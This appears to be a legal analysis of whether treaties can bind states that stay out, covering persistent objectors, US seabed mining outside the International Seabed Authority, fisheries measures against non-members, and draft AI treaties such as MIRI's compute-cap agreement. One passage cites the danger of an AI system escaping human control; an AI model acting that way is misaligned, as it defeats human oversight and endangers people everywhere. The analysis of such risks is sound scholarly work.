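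| Cumulative views | Nothing beyond respect until it agrees | The ban, if silence and custom both support it | Passage rules, and perhaps the ban | The ban |

The buyer has the weakest defence. Under five of the six theories, it can have a duty not to build the fort, and the customary law of succession supports that result without any theory of objective regimes. B would find it harder to stop A's offer to the protester.

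### Can a persistent objector escape?

The best-known supporters of the public-law theory don't argue that a regime binds states that protest, even though a legislature's laws apply to those who voted against them. Klein holds that the parties' claim to settle the matter for everyone stands unless a state specifically objects. Simma described the idea as a presumption "that silence gives consent", which would not bind a state that protests. McNair too relied on the acquiescence of other states. When Rayfuse applied the public-law test to the fisheries agreement, the objections made at the conference were one of the two deciding points.

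Hermann Mosler, a German jurist and judge of the International Court of Justice, suggested a stricter version, in which a regime's legitimacy obliges outsiders at least to acquiesce in it. If they have a duty to acquiesce, protesting can't release them from it. Simma also mentions writers who stress a regime's effectiveness. On their view, a protesting state would presumably have to comply for as long as the regime worked in practice.

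Practice gives this stricter version very little support. Norway dealt with the Soviet protest over Svalbard by obtaining Soviet recognition, and the Antarctic Treaty's members eventually persuaded Malaysia to join. Schweisfurth points out that many socialist states refused to recognise the European Economic Community, although the reasoning of the 1949 opinion on the United Nations allows a large enough group of states to create an organisation whose existence everyone must accept. The Namibia opinion comes closest to ignoring an outsider's wishes, but it concerned a territory that South Africa held unlawfully.

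A state that protests still has limited duties under the theories of territorial competence and respect for lawful arrangements, because neither theory depends on consent. Like the silent state and the user, it must obey lawful local rules and accept that A and B were entitled to make their treaty. But neither theory requires any of the three to refuse A's base.

Protest matters only under the theories that could impose the ban itself, which is a practical problem for B. A government that might want a base in the strait has good reason to protest early and repeatedly, while one with no such plans will probably say nothing. The theories that treat silence as consent would therefore mostly bind states that were never likely to build a base.

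### Does the category add anything?

Sceptics think ordinary law can produce every defensible result in the table. In 1984 the American lawyer Dennis Arrow examined the supposed exceptions to the consent rule, including servitudes, regimes backed by all the great powers and treaties that look like legislation. According to Rayfuse, Arrow concluded that any exception that worked did so because the outsider had consented, and that a treaty's effect on all states was always due to custom.

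Philippe Cahier thought that his two precedents, Åland and Namibia, were too few to establish a customary rule. As Schweisfurth quotes him, the law of succession could explain Åland without appeal to an objective status, and that appeal was also unnecessary for Namibia.

Schweisfurth extends the criticism to Klein, who accepted that no such treaty binds everyone by itself. Klein explained most cases by custom or by the conduct of individual outsiders, and the rest by a power that other states attribute to the treaty's parties. Schweisfurth replies that attributing such a power is a form of open-ended consent. This is convincing if outsiders really did attribute the power. If Klein merely presumed that they had, it is misleading to call the result consent, because nobody asked them.

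Subedi, by contrast, argues that states accept and practise a rule of objective regimes, even though no treaty defines it. The examples include final boundaries, peace arrangements in troubled areas, the independence of strategically placed states, and things that all states use in common. These don't obviously share a legal basis. A boundary lasts because territory needs stable limits, while foreign ships can use a canal because somebody gave them the right. Arrow and Cahier can accept nearly all of Subedi's examples and still deny that they prove a single rule.

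*Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues that an important regime ends outsiders' absolute freedom. That might explain why the silent state could no longer treat the strait as if A and B had never made a treaty. But to stop the silent state from accepting A's base, B would need evidence that the state had lost that particular freedom, most likely by agreeing to the limit itself or through a customary rule.

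The category adds something if it changes how lawyers interpret silence. Normally, a government that ignores a treaty between two other countries has agreed to nothing. If the parties publicly claim in the treaty to settle a place's status in the general interest, Klein would presume that governments that don't object have agreed. That presumption could decide whether the silent state may accept A's base. But the presumption is very close to the rule that most members of the International Law Commission refused to adopt in 1964.

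## What happens when a powerful outsider refuses?

The Soviet Union eventually joined the Svalbard Treaty, and Malaysia joined the Antarctic Treaty. But the United States has stayed out of the treaty on deep-seabed mining for more than forty years, and in late 2026 it is deciding whether to let a company explore and mine the seabed under American law. It does belong to a 1995 agreement on high-seas fishing, which is meant to stop non-members from fishing as they like.

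### Part XI and the American refusal

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on parts of it, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. Part XI of the Convention makes the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty there, and nobody may acquire rights in the minerals except under Part XI. In practice, anyone who wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which must share the benefits of mining fairly among states. The Authority has 172 member states, plus the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

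In December 1970 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration that called the seabed the common heritage of mankind and promised an international regime for it. The declaration passed 108 to none, with 14 abstentions. Ten years later, with the treaty still under negotiation, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act so that American companies could start work. Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* explains that Congress expected the United States to join the eventual convention.

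Ronald Reagan's administration decided in 1982 not to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI, which covers seabed mining, limited production and required companies to sell their mining technology to the International Seabed Authority's own mining company. Reagan thought it gave the United States too little influence, and he objected that later amendments could bind a party that had not agreed to them. In 1983 he accepted most of the Convention's other rules as customary law but insisted that seabed mining was still a freedom of the high seas, open to every nation.

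Several allies had similar doubts. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed mining laws of their own between 1980 and 1985, as did the Soviet Union. In 1984 eight Western states, including the United States, agreed not to license mining in areas another of them had already licensed. The commission preparing the new Authority replied in 1985 that claims made outside the Convention could create no legal rights. Neither position was tested, because nobody was ready to mine.

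The Convention's supporters then changed the terms. A July 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, dropped the amendment procedure that Reagan had disliked, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council if it joined. More than a dozen early parties to the Convention have never formally accepted these changes, but they take part in the Authority under the new terms.

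The 1994 agreement led the allies to join the Convention, and by the end of 1998 the United States was the only member of the 1984 group that had not joined. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent both treaties to the Senate, which has never voted on them. The United States still has an open offer of a seat on the Authority's Council. When the Authority's members elected the Council in July 2026, they recorded that Italy would give up its place if the United States became a member.

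### The 2025 order and the permit applications

In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine under the 1980 Act. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. Two other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts with the Authority, so the group was now working under both systems.

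The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 Act, announced in December 2025 that it had received the company's applications. NOAA published a rule combining the exploration and mining procedures on 21 January 2026 and held public hearings the following week, according to Vinson & Elkins' *NOAA Hearing Provides First Look at Public Sentiment on Deep-Sea Mining Applications*. A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., reported in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

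NOAA has since certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says NOAA failed to publish studies of the likely environmental effects. The claim is under American law and doesn't depend on the Convention. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company said in November it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December.

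These applications are separate from the exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded in November 2026. Those leases cover 31.5 million acres of US federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), where the United States has rights of its own and the Authority has none.

### How the Authority and its members responded

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, responded to the company's announcement by warning that unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". At the July 2026 meetings, many member states agreed that such mining would be unlawful and reaffirmed that only the Authority could control it. Several, including China and Russia, complained that the applications to the United States overlapped about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own mining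 company, which is meant to work for all countries.

The Authority can't regulate the United States, but it has contracts with the company's two other subsidiaries. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The Secretary-General wrote to 21 of them in January 2026, asking among other things whether they were acting consistently with the Convention's legal framework. All reported no problems, but two called the request unlawful. The Authority's technical commission then selected two contractors for further questions.

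Both subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Nauru Ocean Resources asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. In an order of 18 July, the judges let the inquiry continue but unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions properly (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). They have not yet decided whether the Authority broke its own rules.

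Two days later the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract. Many members said the extension implied nothing about whether the company had complied with its obligations. Greenpeace, which had campaigned against the extension, argued that the company had used data collected under its contract with the Authority to support the American application. The Council's caution is understandable, because the judges had just told it to treat the company fairly. But the extension allowed the company's group to pursue an American permit while keeping its contract with the Authority.

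The members were just as hesitant about asking for a legal ruling. In June, the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026) proposed asking the Chamber about mining by states outside the Convention. One question was whether the ban on appropriating the seabed and its resources had become customary law. The others concerned the duty of the Authority's members not to recognise claims to the seabed or rights in minerals taken from it.

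Russia supported the request, and China wanted to ask directly whether an outsider breaks international law by acting alone. Australia replied that nobody had yet established that an opinion was necessary. Britain asked what needed clarifying, and Romania warned members not to use the proceedings as an excuse to avoid existing duties. The Assembly reached no consensus. Malta will coordinate further work on the questions before the Assembly meets again in July 2027.

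The Authority has not authorised any mining either. Its members are still negotiating the necessary regulations, and 46 countries want a ban, a moratorium or a pause. The United States could therefore permit mining before the international rules meant to govern it are in place.

### Does the seabed regime bind the United States?

Under the consent rule, Part XI does not bind the United States as a treaty. Article 137 refers to any "State", while other articles refer to "States Parties", but parties can't bind an outsider by choosing a broader word. The Authority recognises this difficulty, since it asks about customary international law in its draft questions.

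Supporters of a customary rule can cite the 1970 declaration and the Convention's very large membership, which now includes nearly all the states that once had rival mining laws. The United States also generally respected the arrangement for decades. Eos' *Trump Administration to Speed Up Permitting for Deep Sea Mining* reports that the country "mostly followed" the Convention's guidelines, which is why the 2025 order surprised the Authority.

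However, American restraint is weak evidence that the United States felt legally bound. NOAA issued exploration licences under the 1980 Act but never a permit for commercial mining. Greenberg Traurig attributes the lack of demand to missing technology, poor environmental data and doubtful profits. Companies have no reason to mine nodules at a loss, even if the law allows it.

The United States replies that there are two separate systems. In its January 2026 rule, NOAA states that it regulates seabed mining for US citizens and companies, while the Authority regulates it for countries that joined the Convention. The 1980 Act also disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of its resources. On this view, mining is like fishing on the high seas, where a fisherman may keep the catch without owning the ocean.

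Agreement on "non-appropriation" may not settle much, because the United States can accept that no state may own the seabed and still deny that its companies need the Authority's permission to collect nodules. To show that Part XI's central rule binds the United States, supporters need evidence that custom forbids taking the minerals outside the Authority's system. The 1970 declaration helps them because it opposed seabed resource rights that were incompatible with the future regime. But the United States can answer that it voted for a regime still to be negotiated and rejected the one that emerged.

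Even if such a custom exists, the United States can claim the exemption for persistent objectors. It voted against the Convention in 1982, restated its position in 1983 and kept its mining law. Its record since then is less consistent. It signed the 1994 agreement, which removed most of what it had objected to, but never ratified it. It also took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998.

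UiT's *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* reports that some delegations go further and argue that the common heritage principle may be a peremptory norm, which would bind even states that object to it. Their best textual support is Article 311, in which the Convention's parties promise never to make an agreement that departs from the principle. This promise shows how seriously the parties take the principle, but not that states as a whole give it the same rank as the ban on genocide.

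The public-law theory is more promising for the seabed than for Antarctica. A far larger group of states created the seabed regime, they acted in the name of all mankind, and a separate American system could ruin the plan to share the benefits. But under Klein's version of the theory, Reagan's objection would defeat the claim that the regime binds the United States. Only the stricter version, which overrides protests, could still support that claim.

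So the case for a duty to obtain the Authority's permission is weak, but that doesn't mean other states must accept an American permit. A NOAA permit to mine part of the Pacific seabed can no more bind China or France than Part XI can bind the United States. The Authority could give another company a contract for the same nodules. Each company would then have a right under its own system but no obvious court in which to enforce it against the other, which is a serious risk for anyone lending to either.

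### Must outsiders obey the fishing rules?

On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the law of the country whose flag it flies. This creates what Franckx, in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement*, calls the free-rider problem. If most countries cut their catches so that a stock can recover, a country that refuses can profit by catching the fish they left, and its refusal alone can spoil the agreement for everyone else.

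The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement deals with outsiders that refuse by allowing only states that accept the regional organisation's rules to fish the stocks it regulates. The agreement has been in force since December 2001. The United States ratified it in 1996 but has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which the agreement implements.

Orrego Vicuña's argument for calling this an objective regime begins with the freedom to fish, which he said was never a right to fish without regulation or in a way that defeats conservation. The agreement leaves the right to fish intact and sets the conditions for using it. A state that could join an organisation or apply its rules, but refuses to do either, may therefore lawfully lose access to the fish. He thought that international law was already moving in this direction and that the agreement only made the change explicit.

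The argument is strongest against outsiders that belong to the 1982 Convention, because they have already promised to cooperate in conserving high-seas fish. But that promise doesn't require them to accept a particular organisation's quota. An outsider could negotiate in good faith, propose different limits and still fail to agree.

Rayfuse points out that the 1995 agreement does extend each organisation's rules to states outside that organisation, provided they have joined the agreement. By ratifying it, they consent to respect organisations they may never join. Their vessels must follow the rules or stay away, and parties may board them on the high seas to check. This is consistent with the consent rule, so it doesn't support Orrego Vicuña's claim about states that have not ratified the agreement.

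The United States supports fishing rules that make access to a common resource depend on accepting a regional organisation's authority, but it relies on high-seas freedom to reject much the same condition for seabed mining. These positions are legally compatible because it consented to the fishing treaty and not the seabed one. But an American official who claimed that the fishing rules bind outsiders would have trouble explaining why the mining rules don't.

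### Ports, trade documents and vessel lists

The parties to fishing agreements have found ways to pressure outsiders without settling that argument. A boat that fishes freely on the high seas still needs somewhere to land its catch and someone to buy it. The parties control many of the ports and markets, and can set conditions on access to them under their own law.

Ports are the simplest example. They lie within a state's territory, and a foreign ship generally has no right to enter except in distress. The 1995 agreement lets parties inspect fishing boats in port and refuse landings if the catch undermined the conservation rules. A 2009 treaty on port measures, in force since 2016, requires its parties to deny a vessel entry when they have enough proof of illegal fishing. If C's trawler arrives in Cape Town with unregulated fish, South Africa can turn it away without showing that C broke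 a treaty, because the trawler had no right to unload there.

Treaty members can regulate the fish an outsider sells instead of the boat that caught it. Since 2000, members of the commission that manages Antarctic marine life have required papers for toothfish, an expensive deep-water species sold as Chilean sea bass. The papers record which vessel caught the fish and where, and the authorities of the flag state or the landing port must confirm the details. Members refuse imports without these papers. An outsider can reject the scheme, but it then loses some of the best customers.

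A shipowner can escape pressure on one country by registering the boat in another, sometimes within days, so regional organisations publish lists of the vessels themselves, including those from non-member states. Members may then refuse a listed boat port services, fishing licences and a new flag, and stop their companies from supplying it. Several organisations also presume that a non-member's boat seen fishing in their area has undermined the rules. Its captain can rebut this, for example by showing that the catch came from elsewhere.

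These measures can persuade a government to join. In 1996 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, one of the regional organisations, told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama because their boats were undermining its limits. Panama joined the commission in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005. The bans gave each government a good reason to join, though perhaps not the only one. Once they had joined, the commission never had to prove that its rules had bound them as non-members.

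Other promises to the outsider may limit what the parties can do at home. Chile closed its ports to Spanish boats catching swordfish just outside its waters. In 2000 the European Community complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that this violated the rules on the transit of goods, while Chile brought a case about conservation before the Law of the Sea tribunal. The two sides suspended both cases in 2001 and later settled, so neither body ruled on whether the port ban was lawful.

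### Could the same pressure work on the seabed?

A mining company needs more help than a trawler does: a specialised ship, lenders, insurers, a port and a plant that can process nodules. Many of these are in countries that belong to the Authority. The Metals Company's American subsidiary has an agreement for technology and equipment with Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, according to Greenpeace. Switzerland and the Netherlands are both members of the Authority, so Part XI binds them whether or not it binds the United States. Article 139 makes them responsible for ensuring that mining by companies they control follows Part XI's rules.

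At the July meetings the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, urged members to stop their citizens and companies from taking part in unilateral mining. It also suggested a blacklist of companies, similar to the lists of vessels that fishing organisations keep. States could do most of this without an advisory opinion about the United States. But they would need to know what Part XI requires of them, so the proposed questions on non-recognition may be more useful than the question about custom.

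The United States would be much harder to pressure than Honduras was. It has its own ports, banks and customers, and could pay for processing plants at home. It could also retaliate against a country that blocked its companies. Members of the Authority would have to weigh that risk against their interest in the seabed, and the Council's decision to extend Nauru Ocean Resources' contract suggests that many would rather move slowly. But if nodule mining is barely profitable, even a modest increase in the price of ships or insurance could keep companies from using an American permit.

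The legal dispute would return if a country banned metals made from American-licensed nodules. The United States could complain that the ban broke WTO rules, and the importing country would have to defend it under the exceptions in those rules, such as the one for conserving exhaustible natural resources. If that defence failed, the country might argue that the ban was a lawful response to an earlier American breach of international law, but it would then have to prove that the United States was bound by the law it was accused of breaking.

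## Could an AI regime claim effect on states that stay out?

Computers that train AI systems are nearly always inside some country's territory, unlike the seabed that the United States may open to mining, so it is much harder for other states to claim authority over them. No treaty limiting AI development is in force in late 2026, but detailed drafts exist, and the fullest would let members act against states that refuse to join. Lawyers have written little, if anything, that applies the doctrine of objective regimes to AI, so testing it means extending criteria they developed for islands and canals.

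### AI treaties in late 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), it legally binds the states that ratify it, unlike earlier texts. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification. The European Union ratified it in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

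China and Russia have not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and an outside state can join only if the signatories agree unanimously. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* notes that the convention also exempts AI used for national security. A government that ratified it could therefore still train a powerful model for its army.

China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to create it (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam and Togo were among those that signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members,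 according to a blog post that relays a foreign ministry briefing (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and help for developing countries, neither of which amounts to a ban.

Calls for stronger measures grew in September 2026. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, argued that governments had managed global risks before and gave nuclear weapons as an example.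 The precedent is mixed, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway.

### How the drafts deal with outsiders

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the belief that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

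The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs (the computations that create or alter an AI model) that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

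Most of the clauses about outsiders put duties on members. Under Article I, each member must help with reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in other states, or at least not obstruct them. Under Article VI, members by default refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Article X encourages but does not require members to cooperate in watching outsiders. None of this conflicts with the consent rule, because states may promise one another not to sell chips to an outsider.

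The provision on surprise inspections is less clear, but it probably requires only members to let inspectors in. Once the coalition's Executive Council calls for an inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. On its own, that phrase would cover C. But the inspectors need the approval of "the Party being inspected", and the limit of 20 inspections a year applies to "a given Party's territory".

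Article XII goes furthest. Any member may take "Protective Actions" against a state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article II also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so if C trained another model of that size, members could treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence.

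Under treaty law, C can't violate an agreement it never joined. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. This claim rests on general international law and is difficult to defend, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, which a training run is not in any ordinary sense, and many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence altogether.

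If general law forbids the strike, Article XII can't make it lawful, because the Charter prevails over its members' other treaties and C has not given up the Charter's protection. The treaty's members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but that promise would not stop C from defending itself. The precedents in the MIRI draft include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that states sometimes carry out such strikes, but they don't establish that the law allows them.

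A state that leaves the agreement is in a slightly different position from C. Under Article XV it must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It is still a member then, so the duty rests on its consent. After it leaves, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Members could argue that it accepted this risk when it joined, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to an attack on itself.

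Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what members should do if an outsider catches up. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that members will press them to sign. If an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, Finke thinks the members might be able to use Article 62 of the Vienna Convention to end their own duties. Article 62 excuses a party, in narrow cases, after a fundamental change of circumstances.

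Finke also recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. Members could then respond before an outsider that started building got ahead. Under this approach, the outsider's progress may release members from the ban without the outsider having broken any promise.

Other proposals depend more on deterrence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 under "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat of having its compute destroyed might restrain a government that had no legal duty to comply, so its restraint would be poor evidence that the agreement bound outsiders.

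### Testing a model treaty

Suppose that the United States, China and most other leading AI states agree that nobody anywhere may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations. State C, which has its own chips, power stations and engineers, stays out. It protests in the first month and repeats the protest every year. Then a company begins a run above that limit at a data centre in C.

The treaty meets the general-interest requirement fairly easily if the danger is close to what its supporters fear. C could still argue that the treaty is unfair. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI draft would let people keep using those models but stop a newcomer from training its own. Newcomers to regulated fisheries have a similar grievance. Even if everybody agreed that the treaty was fair and necessary, its importance alone would not bind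 C.

The treaty regulates an activity wherever it happens, but Waldock's 1964 article on objective regimes covered only treaties about particular places. Members could attach a list of the world's large data centres, but the list would include C's data centres without C's agreement, and C could build new ones that aren't on it.

C's company could also rent chips in Japan over the internet. The run would then take place on Japanese soil, and Japan could forbid it under its own law. The MIRI draft leaves room for such remote access, since the chips would stay under monitoring. Members can therefore use their authority over their own territory even against foreign companies, but that authority does not extend to the data centre in C.

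The argument for an objective regime fails mainly for lack of consent. Waldock required every state with legal authority over the place to agree, as A did for its island, but C is the owner here and has refused. C's data centre also stands on land that everyone recognises as C's, unlike the land in the hardest Antarctic case, which belonged to nobody.

This requirement also means that the doctrine would add very little to an AI treaty. Only states with large data centres can host a banned run, so the states whose consent Waldock required are the same ones that the treaty must bind, and any of them that consents could join the treaty instead.

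The phrase "nobody, anywhere" expresses clearly enough an intention to bind everyone, but wording alone does not bind a state that stays out. Article 137 of the Law of the Sea Convention is also addressed to every state, and that did not make it binding as a treaty on the United States, which has not joined the convention.

C's protests defeat any argument from silence, including Klein's presumption that states which don't object have agreed. If a ban on large training runs became customary law, C could claim the exemption for persistent objectors. As with the bases in the strait, the states with the most to lose will protest early, and those that stay silent will mainly be countries with no large data centres.

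Suppose one of those silent countries ignores the treaty in 2027 and buys enough chips for a banned training run in 2032. Waldock's rule would have held it to the ban if its time to protest had run out. Recognising an AI treaty as an objective regime would probably make the most difference in a case like this. But the country's silence is poor evidence of consent, because it had no large training runs to defend in 2027. Waldock's rule would not apply anyway unless the country had also consented to the treaty as the state where its data centre stands.

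The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and deals with a danger that nobody doubts, yet only a few writers, such as the Soviet lawyers whom Schweisfurth answered, have argued that the treaty itself bound India, Pakistan and Israel. An AI treaty with fewer members and a less settled factual basis would have a weaker claim to bind states that stay out.

### The case for binding C

A supporter of a wider effect would probably begin with the scale of the danger. Troops on an island threaten the neighbours, but an AI system that escaped human control could threaten everybody, including the people of C. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A single state's refusal could therefore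 defeat the treaty's purpose, and the public-law theory is strongest in such cases.

The supporter could add that C never had a right to endanger other countries from its own soil. The Trail Smelter tribunal (1941) held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in the United States. Customary law now requires states to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across their borders. On this view, the members would only be spelling out a duty that C already has. This fits the argument in *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* about outsiders losing their absolute freedom.

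That is a good argument that C has some duty, but the duty comes from custom, and C would owe it even without the treaty. The treaty could be evidence of what careful governments do, and C would be wise to explain why its own precautions are adequate. But reasonable care is a flexible standard, so it doesn't make 10²⁴ operations the legal limit in C, particularly when Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. The smelter tribunal also had clear evidence of past damage. The members would be asking C to stop a run because of what the finished model might do, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

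McNair's view of the great powers and their peace settlements provides another argument, because an agreement between the United States and China to end an AI race could resemble one of those settlements. But the main burdens of those settlements fell on states that had signed them or on later owners of the same land. Russia signed the 1856 convention on Åland, for example, and Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. The Vienna Convention makes a special allowance for duties imposed on an aggressor, but this wouldn't cover C, which hasn't attacked anyone.

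The comparison with the old peace settlements also raises the fear of great-power rule that many members of the International Law Commission expressed in 1964. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and it can amend the treaty without the approval of the other member states. States that join would at least have accepted this arrangement in advance, but C would have to follow rules that two governments could change whenever they agreed.

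The last argument is that if 150 states joined the AI treaty, they would be a vast majority of the international community, like the states that created the United Nations. But the 1949 opinion only required outsiders to accept that the UN existed as a legal person. By the same reasoning, C would have to accept that the AI treaty was lawful among its members. It could not claim that they wronged it merely by stopping large training runs at home or agreeing not to supply chips to non-members. The treaty would be opposable to C in that sense, but C's own company could continue its training runs.

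### Narrower arrangements that fit better

Some parts of an AI regime could be much closer to the older examples. Suppose members stop training large models at home and build a shared computing centre on A's territory. A signs the treaty, the site is fenced and its location is defined, and the treaty bars anyone from seizing it or using it for war. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, so such a centre could fit a later stage of their plan.

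If A then cedes the land to D, the customary rule on territorial regimes gives the members a good argument that D must respect the centre's status. The 1978 convention on succession does not pass on a duty to host a foreign military base, so D might reply that the centre was one. That reply could have some force, since Scher and colleagues note that an alternative agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities. Members who want the status to survive a change of owner should keep the site civilian.

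The centre's protected status would achieve less against C, because the UN Charter already forbids C from attacking A. As with the locks at Panama, the status would matter most if C were lawfully fighting A and the centre were helping A's forces, but C would still not have agreed to that status.

Another idea in the MIRI draft would weaken the centre's protection. Members could move important computing equipment to other countries, so that the remaining members could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. They could not do this if the equipment had a status that forbade everyone to touch it.

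An international agency could have a wider legal effect than the training ban itself, because on the 1949 reasoning non-member states would have to accept its legal personality if enough states had created it. The World AI Cooperation Organization has far too few members for that. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, but its 38 founding members are only about a fifth of the UN's membership.

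An AI agency with far more members could claim compensation from C if C were responsible for injuring one of its inspectors, but it could not make C admit inspectors. C could also choose to sign an agreement with the agency, in which case the number of members would hardly matter.

Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has repeatedly said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status would complicate ordinary membership. Each step relies on Taiwan's consent, so the arrangement avoids the problem that objective regimes are supposed to solve, which is how to bind states that have not consented.

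Inspection arrangements might also survive a change of owner. Under the MIRI draft, members accept continuous checks at declared data centres, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use. If the treaty named each site and barred large chip clusters there unless they were monitored, that restriction on land use could plausibly pass to D.

A duty to admit and help inspectors is less likely to pass, because D would have to keep cooperating with an agency it never joined. McNair made a similar objection in 1950 to South Africa's duty to report to the United Nations. A new agreement is safer than relying on the general law of succession. The United States chose a new agreement when the Soviet Union broke up, to preserve START I, an arms treaty with many on-site inspections. In 1992 it signed a protocol with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan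 in which those four states took on the Soviet duties.

### Reaching outsiders by other means

The surest way to bind C is to persuade it to join. The MIRI draft offers a practical reason to do so, since members may own large clusters under supervision and can normally buy chips from one another. The Council of Europe's convention lets each signatory block a newcomer, so it is a poor model for a ban that needs every capable state. The Loop expects a UN treaty on AI to face difficulties like those of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

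Members can press C quite hard to join, but Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. Trade pressure doesn't normally make a treaty void. But if C joined because members threatened to bomb its data centres, it could later argue that it had never validly consented. A state that joined out of fear of the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft could therefore have grounds to argue that the agreement doesn't bind it.

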